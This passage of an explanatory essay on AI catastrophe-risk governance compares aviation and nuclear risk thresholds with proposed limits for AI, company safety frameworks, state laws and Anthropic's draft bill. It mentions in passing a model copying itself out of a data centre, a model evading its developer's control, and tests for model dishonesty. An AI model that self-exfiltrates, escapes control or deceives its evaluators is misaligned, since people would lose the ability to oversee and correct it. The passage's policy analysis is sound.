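A panel can answer a narrower question much faster. Suppose a company announces a new way to attack an encryption standard, and a government asks a group of cryptographers whether the standard is still safe. If the attack works, organisations around the world will have to replace the standard.

The cryptographers could answer quickly because they would have a specific attack and a specific standard to consider. Cryptographers agree that an attack should be measured by how much computation it needs. If the company published its mathematical argument in full, they would also have all the evidence and could check every step. They would not have to predict how companies, criminals or an unfamiliar kind of AI would behave.

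When cryptographers assess an announced attack on a standard, their answer covers only that attack and does not show that nobody will ever find a better one. Asking whether any future AI system could cause human extinction is like asking whether anyone will ever break a standard by any method, and it is harder because nobody agrees on how to measure the AI equivalent of an attack. Panels might make faster progress on AI by taking narrower questions, such as whether a particular model can copy itself out of a particular data centre.

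### Whether a standing body should publish a bound

A standing body could ask the same question every year, using a fixed definition of catastrophe, a fixed period and the same stated assumptions about precautions. Published estimates differ on all three, so nobody can tell whether a change from one survey to the next reflects new evidence. The IPCC's repeated assessments of warming show how valuable continuity can be.

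Even when scientific bodies refuse to publish a number, ministers hear estimates from company employees, campaigners and newspapers. A scientific body could at least publish the full range of its members' estimates, the reasons for them and a separate rating of the evidence. It could also correct people who quote a point estimate as a bound.

An upper bound is much harder to defend. The UN panel could collect 40 probabilities, but even the highest would be an opinion, and voting on opinions doesn't produce evidence that the risk is below a given figure. If the panel published "below 10%", a government might treat the figure as a measurement and relax. A panel that needs broad agreement might also choose a number because few members object to it, and the panel's prestige would then give that number more weight than the reasoning behind it deserves.

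Companies also hold much of the relevant evidence. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and they largely design the safety tests for their own systems. Government experts mainly receive the results developers choose to share, so confidence in safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Some promising tests look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal calculations, but outsiders need deeper access to run them on a closed model.

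Selective disclosure can undermine even a simple bound. Suppose a company shares 300 tests with no failures, which support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. If it ran 400 tests and the 100 it withheld included two failures, the correct bound is about 1.6%. The error would be much larger if those 100 were the only realistic tests. A panel therefore needs to know about every test a company ran, including abandoned ones, and voluntary disclosure cannot guarantee that.

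A law could give a panel the right to demand these records, as drug regulators can demand trial results. The panel would then have to keep some records confidential for commercial or security reasons, so outsiders could not check the whole argument as Kent checked the collider reports. Letting reviewers disclose whether anything important is missing, as METR could in its latest review of Anthropic, would partly remedy this.

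Better access to models would improve the evidence about current systems but would not supply a probability bound for future ones. The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models itself. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute said on 30 November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. An expert body can defend this judgement about the evidence without giving a probability. The judgement gives a government a reason to ask developers for better evidence, but the government still has to decide what developers may do in the meantime.

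## Numerical limits on acceptable risk and their use for AI

Aviation and nuclear power regulators decide what operators may do partly by setting risk thresholds, which are levels of probability and harm above which an activity is not acceptable. Some researchers want similar limits for advanced AI, including one on the yearly chance of human extinction. No government has adopted such limits. Existing rules mostly tie safeguards to what AI systems can do, or define a catastrophe without setting a maximum acceptable probability for it.

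### How aviation and nuclear power chose their limits

The best-known limit in aviation is one in a billion per flying hour, for any fault that would stop an airliner from flying on and landing safely. Regulators derived it from accident records. Airliners at the time had about one serious accident per million flying hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic faults and gave each an equal share:

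10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

The limit of one crash in a billion hours applies to each possible system fault separately. The assumed number of such faults, 100, was chosen arbitrarily. An aircraft with 100 possible faults, each at the limit, would crash from system faults once in ten million hours, which is 100 times the rate allowed for a single fault.

Britain's nuclear regulator uses two limits for the yearly risk that accidents at a site will kill a particular member of the public. A risk above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. British safety officials justified these levels in 1988 by comparing them with risks people already lived with. One in 10,000 was about the yearly risk of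 dying in a road accident, and one in a million is about a ten-thousandth of an average Briton's yearly risk of dying from any cause.

Most regulators appear to have copied their limits from another industry or country, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). Others, including the British, looked at the risks people accept in daily life, and a few weighed costs against benefits. Copying helps explain why so many fields limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year. Limits for accidents that kill many people at once vary much more.

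| Field | Event | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | One type of catastrophic fault | 1 in a billion per flying hour | same figure |
| UK nuclear sites | Death of a particular member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| UK nuclear sites | Accident that kills at least 100 people | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
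| Swiss industrial sites and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | 1 in a billion a year | 1 in 100 billion a year |

For events that kill 1,000 people, Swiss regulators accept a level of risk 100,000 times lower than British regulators do. No calculation could show which limit is right, because the difference reflects how much safety each authority chose to demand of a particular activity.

There also needs to be a way to check whether a limit is met. Testing cannot confirm a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, so aviation authorities do not ask for a measured failure rate for software. They classify each fault by how bad its effects would be and require stricter design, review and testing for the worst ones. They believe that engineers who follow this procedure will meet the limit.

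### Proposals for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has argued that developers should have to show regulators that a system is safe before releasing it, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. He thought "safe" alone was too vague a requirement. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a US Senate forum, he asked for proof that a system would not do certain clearly unacceptable things, such as copying itself or breaking into other computers. The statement contains no numerical limit.

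He later gave one. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) quotes him as reasoning that if a one in ten million chance per year of a nuclear meltdown is acceptable, the limit for extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

That multiple corresponds to an extinction risk of about 0.1% a year. The same article lists much higher estimates, of 10% to 25%, from the heads of AI companies. If the 10% estimate covers the next ten years, it is one million to ten million times Russell's limit, so his multiple is too small for the estimates he was responding to.

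The comparison with a meltdown is loose. American regulators use a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor-year for serious core damage, a thousand times more lenient than Russell's starting point. But a meltdown may kill nobody, as at Three Mile Island in 1979, whereas extinction would kill about eight billion people. Russell's limits allow between 8 and 80 expected deaths a year, and Kent's limit for collider experiments was at least a million times stricter. Russell's numbers are best read as a rough minimum standard. The estimates are so far above every proposed limit that the exact level makes no practical difference.

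In an October 2025 statement that Russell signed, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement does not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not sign it.

Asking for a scientific consensus that a system is safe is easier than asking for a probability that nobody knows how to calculate, but it doesn't specify what level of risk counts as safe. One scientist may call a system safe at a risk of 1%, and another only at one in a million. The size of the dissenting minority also matters. If nine out of ten scientists put the risk at zero and the tenth puts it at 10%, most people would call that a consensus, but the average estimate is still 1%.

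Koessler and her co-authors, from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed using a risk threshold mainly to decide where capability thresholds should go. A made-up example shows the steps:

1. A regulator decides that no AI model may raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack that kills 50 people by more than one in 10,000.
2. Analysts estimate that 100 criminal groups attempt such an attack each year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success.
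3. They also estimate that a model able to pass a certain hacking test would make each group ten times as likely to succeed. That adds nine in a million per group, or nine in 10,000 in total.
4. The added risk is nine times the limit, so safeguards must remove at least eight-ninths of it, or 89%.

Passing the hacking test becomes the capability threshold, and the standard for safeguards is that they remove 89% of the added risk. A developer can then run the test without estimating any deaths. The threshold and the standard still depend on guesses about the number of groups and their chances. Doubling the number of groups, for example, would raise the 89% to 94%. But critics can see and dispute those guesses, which they cannot do when a company picks the test by intuition.

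Koessler and colleagues think a risk threshold should inform decisions but not determine them until risk estimates become more reliable. They still think a company should commit to a limit in advance, because one that estimates the risk first can then decide that the result is acceptable. Measuring risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would also show whether a company is spending heavily to reduce one danger while neglecting a larger one.

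Under a more ambitious plan, outside assessors would estimate each company's total risk and the government would cap it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses figures from a worked example of this plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the example, 18 months of AI development at full speed carry a 75% chance of catastrophe, and the cap reduces it to about 40%. Both figures are judgements made for the scenario. A cap that leaves a 40% risk is an emergency measure, and a nuclear regulator would not call that risk acceptable.

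### What companies adopted

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could base the thresholds on estimates of risk, on their models' capabilities or on other criteria, and most chose capabilities. Testing whether a model helps novices with a dangerous task is much easier than estimating how many people will die as a result. But a capability threshold does not show how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place.

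*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable meaning. SaferAI carried out the review, and its staff had also helped to write the model policy behind the criteria, so the scores partly reflect its preferences. Readers who don't share those preferences can still check whether a policy states a limit.

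Several companies measure marginal risk, with their competitors as the baseline. This can make sense for a company deciding whether its own release would change anything, but it is seriously flawed as a rule for the whole industry because it lets risk compound. If each new model may add up to 10% to the risk from the models already available, ten releases that all pass can multiply the risk by 2.6.

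Koessler and colleagues point out that each company might also behave recklessly because it expects the others to. In 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A fixed baseline, such as the risk in a particular year or the risk without any advanced AI, would stop the standard from drifting, though it would become harder to estimate over time.

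### What governments adopted

The European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign must write down criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The criteria must include measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, and companies may add estimates of risk. Companies must also leave a safety margin and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. Each company sets its own limit, subject to oversight by the EU's AI Office.

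American state laws define the harm more precisely. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced model will contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
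- a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
- the model evading the control of its developer or user

This sets a minimum severity of harm but not a probability, so it is an incomplete risk threshold. It also puts an accident that injures 51 people in the same category as human extinction. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety policy, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not require them to show that the risk is below any particular level.

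New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. It would have banned releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the definition into line with California's. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 and will require yearly independent audits from 2028. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law.

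### The burden of proof in Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests and to give the government legal power to block or delay dangerous models (Quartz, 2026). On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

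The draft puts the burden of proof on the government. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model and make a detailed case of its own. The court would not have to defer to the department or to independent evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

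The word "imminent" could matter more than either number. A 1% chance of extinction over ten years amounts to 80 million expected deaths, far more than 50, but a judge could reasonably decide that a 1% risk spread over a decade is not imminent. The developer would also hold most of the evidence the government needs to prove its case. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), but the companies could choose and pay their evaluators.

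If the government did not have to go to court to block models, officials could use that power against a company they disliked, and Hashim writes that the current administration had already targeted Anthropic. Hashim also credits the draft with better rules on company security than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill introduced in July. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted and that the company would revise the part that overrides state laws (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). A law could protect companies from abuse without requiring proof of imminent disaster by letting a developer appeal to a judge while still requiring it to show that its model is safe.

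| Rule or proposal | Who has to make the case | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's 2023 statement | Developer | The system is safe and will not do certain things |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Anyone who wants to build superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer | The risk is acceptable under the developer's own criteria |
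| California's SB 53 | Developer | It has published a safety policy and follows it |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Government | The model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of the stated harm |

### Objections to a numerical limit

A numerical limit on risk is useful only if people can tell what it covers. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, argues that "AI" is too imprecise a hazard for a meaningful risk figure, and asks which outcomes count as similarly bad to extinction. Published estimates can also be unclear about what they cover. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists an estimate of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with no time period. Another, reportedly from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, is 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.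 The second estimate works out at about 33% a year, but the first can't be converted to a yearly figure, so it can't be compared with a yearly limit.

Regulators can fix this by specifying the harm, the period, the places where the harm counts and how directly the AI system must have caused it. They would also need to say whether the limit applies to a model, a company or the whole industry, since ten companies that each take a one-in-a-million risk create a total risk of one in 100,000. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 regulators replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which kept the total about the same. AI regulators could make similar choices, though they would have to decide which harms are too indirect for a developer to answer for.

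The lack of data is a harder problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that an AI catastrophe has never occurred and that there is no standard method for estimating its probability. Automatically approving any model below a calculated limit would therefore be unwise. Missing data are not a reason to approve a model either. If the developer has the burden of proof, a developer who cannot estimate the risk has not shown that it is within the limit.

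Limits of this kind are also designed for failures that happen by chance, while some of the worst AI risks involve someone trying to cause harm. The aviation limit covers faults but not bombs or hijackers. American nuclear regulators handle attacks separately, by describing an attacking force that every plant must resist, without estimating how often such a force will appear. AI regulators could do the same for misuse and theft, for instance by requiring a company to secure its model against a specified class of criminal or government hacker. This approach works less well for loss of control, because nobody can yet describe what a much more capable system might try.

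Finally, a company that must stay below a limit has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that regulators check the estimates or make their own. They would also give each step of a scenario to a different assessor, so that no one can adjust the whole calculation to reach a desired result. Aviation shows how much can depend on the assessor. Boeing's engineers rated an unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's new flight-control software as less than catastrophic because they assumed that pilots would react correctly within seconds, so the one-in-a-billion limit did not apply to it. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

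Outside assessors help only if they are free to reach unwelcome conclusions. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the lawyer Charlie Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". Using capability thresholds instead of a numerical limit does not remove the conflict of interest, because a company can still run a weak test or decide that its safeguards are adequate.

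### The ten-thousandfold comparison

One argument for stopping or slowing AI development needs only rough figures. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is about 1% a year, roughly ten thousand times the one-in-a-million limit that many regulators use. Anyone who wants to approve the work under that limit must therefore believe that the estimate is at least ten thousand times too high.

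The comparison can be repeated for less alarming forecasts, with each risk spread evenly over the years to 2100:

| Estimate | Risk per year | Multiple of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: 10% in ten years | 1.05% | 10,500 |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament: 3% by 2100 | 0.039% | 390 |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament: 0.38% by 2100 | 0.0049% | 49 |
| Sceptical group in the later study: 0.12% by 2100 | 0.0016% | 16 |

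Even the sceptics' estimates are above the limit, although theirs and the superforecasters' would fall in the middle band of the British nuclear rules, where the operator must keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonable. The estimates of the college graduates who first saw examples of improbable events would be well within the limit.

The argument loses most of its force if the 10% estimate carries no information about the risk. If Hubinger would have given the same figure whether the true risk was one in a billion or one in two, the figure is not evidence about the risk, and neither is its ratio to a limit of one in a million.

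However, discarding the estimate does not bring the risk below the limit. Suppose a regulator thinks there is only one chance in 1,000 that the estimate of 1% a year is right, and that otherwise the risk is zero. The regulator's own estimate is then one in 100,000 a year, which is still ten times the limit. To meet the limit, the regulator would have to think there is less than one chance in 10,000 that the 1% figure is right. Somebody could claim that much confidence about an invented danger such as the pencilet, but it is much harder to justify when informed people have studied the question for years and still disagree.

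The comparison therefore shows what a developer would have to prove, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous AI is. If developers have the burden of proof, they currently fail the test, because nobody has published an argument that could support a risk as low as one in a million. If critics have the burden, they must first show that the 10% figure deserves some weight, and the ten-thousandfold gap does not help them do that.

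The limits also concern different harms. The limit of one in a million a year applies to the death of one person near an industrial site. A yearly extinction risk of one in a million would give each individual the same risk, but it would amount to 8,000 expected deaths a year, and everyone would die at once. British nuclear rules set a stricter limit, one in ten million a year, for an accident that kills only 100 people. The individual limit is therefore too lenient for extinction. The aviation figure of one in a billion is even less suitable, because it applies to a single fault during one hour of flight. If it applied to extinction for every hour of a year, it would allow a yearly risk of about nine in a million.

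### Weighing the benefits

Limits on industrial accidents already take some benefits into account, since regulators could achieve zero risk by closing every power station but choose not to. Advanced AI might bring much larger benefits, including faster economic growth and cures for diseases, and some economists argue that these could justify a risk far above one in a million.

Charles Jones of Stanford worked through an example in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). AI raises average consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. Society can stop at any time and keep the gains. If people value a year of life at v times a year's consumption, another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

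10% > 1% × v

so society should stop when v reaches 10. Jones starts v at 6, and it rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra money. The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value:

- With a standard assumption under which each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, society should continue for 40 years. Consumption becomes 55 times higher, and the total risk of extinction is 33%.
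- If extra money loses its value faster, society should stop after about four and a half years. Consumption is 57% higher, and the total risk is about 4%.

In both versions, a risk of 1% a year is acceptable for at least a few years, which is ten thousand times the one-in-a-million limit. Jones also finds that people should accept more risk if AI lengthens their lives, because they are then risking years of life to gain more of them.

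The example shows that no single limit follows from the size of the harm alone. It does not show that a 1% yearly risk is acceptable, because it assumes that the risk stays the same however long people wait. If a delay would allow researchers to make AI safer, society should compare using it now with using it later, and waiting would lose only the benefits AI would have brought during the delay. The calculation also treats humanity as one person who enjoys the gains and bears the risk, but shareholders and people in rich countries might receive much of the benefit while everyone would share the risk.

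The same method can justify spending a lot on safety. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. Jones made this point in a 2025 paper on how much to spend to reduce the risk from AI.

Regulators have little experience setting risk limits that account for benefits as broad as AI's. The shipping industry used aviation to derive an acceptable ratio of deaths to benefits, and measured the benefits by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue would miss many benefits of AI, such as basic scientific discoveries.

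### What risk the public accepts

People might accept more or less risk from AI than a formula would justify. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared accident rates with benefits and concluded that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. Extinction would also kill people who never used AI, so by Starr's reasoning the limit should be strict.

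Starr assumed that people find the risks they live with acceptable. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested this in 1978 by surveying people in Oregon, and found that they wanted most activities to be safer. This weakens the British method of basing limits on everyday risks, since people may tolerate dangerous roads only because they have no alternative.

A few surveys have asked how much risk people would accept from automated systems. In a 2019 study, Peng Liu and colleagues asked people in China how many deaths they would accept from self-driving cars. People tolerated the cars as much as human drivers only if the cars were about four to five times safer. This figure is useful for a technology that has a known accident rate to improve on, but there is no such baseline for extinction.

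In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported the existing pattern of fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns for delaying development until that proof exists, and the question did not mention what people might lose by waiting. It also gave no probability, so respondents who wanted proof of safety may have had very different levels of risk in mind.
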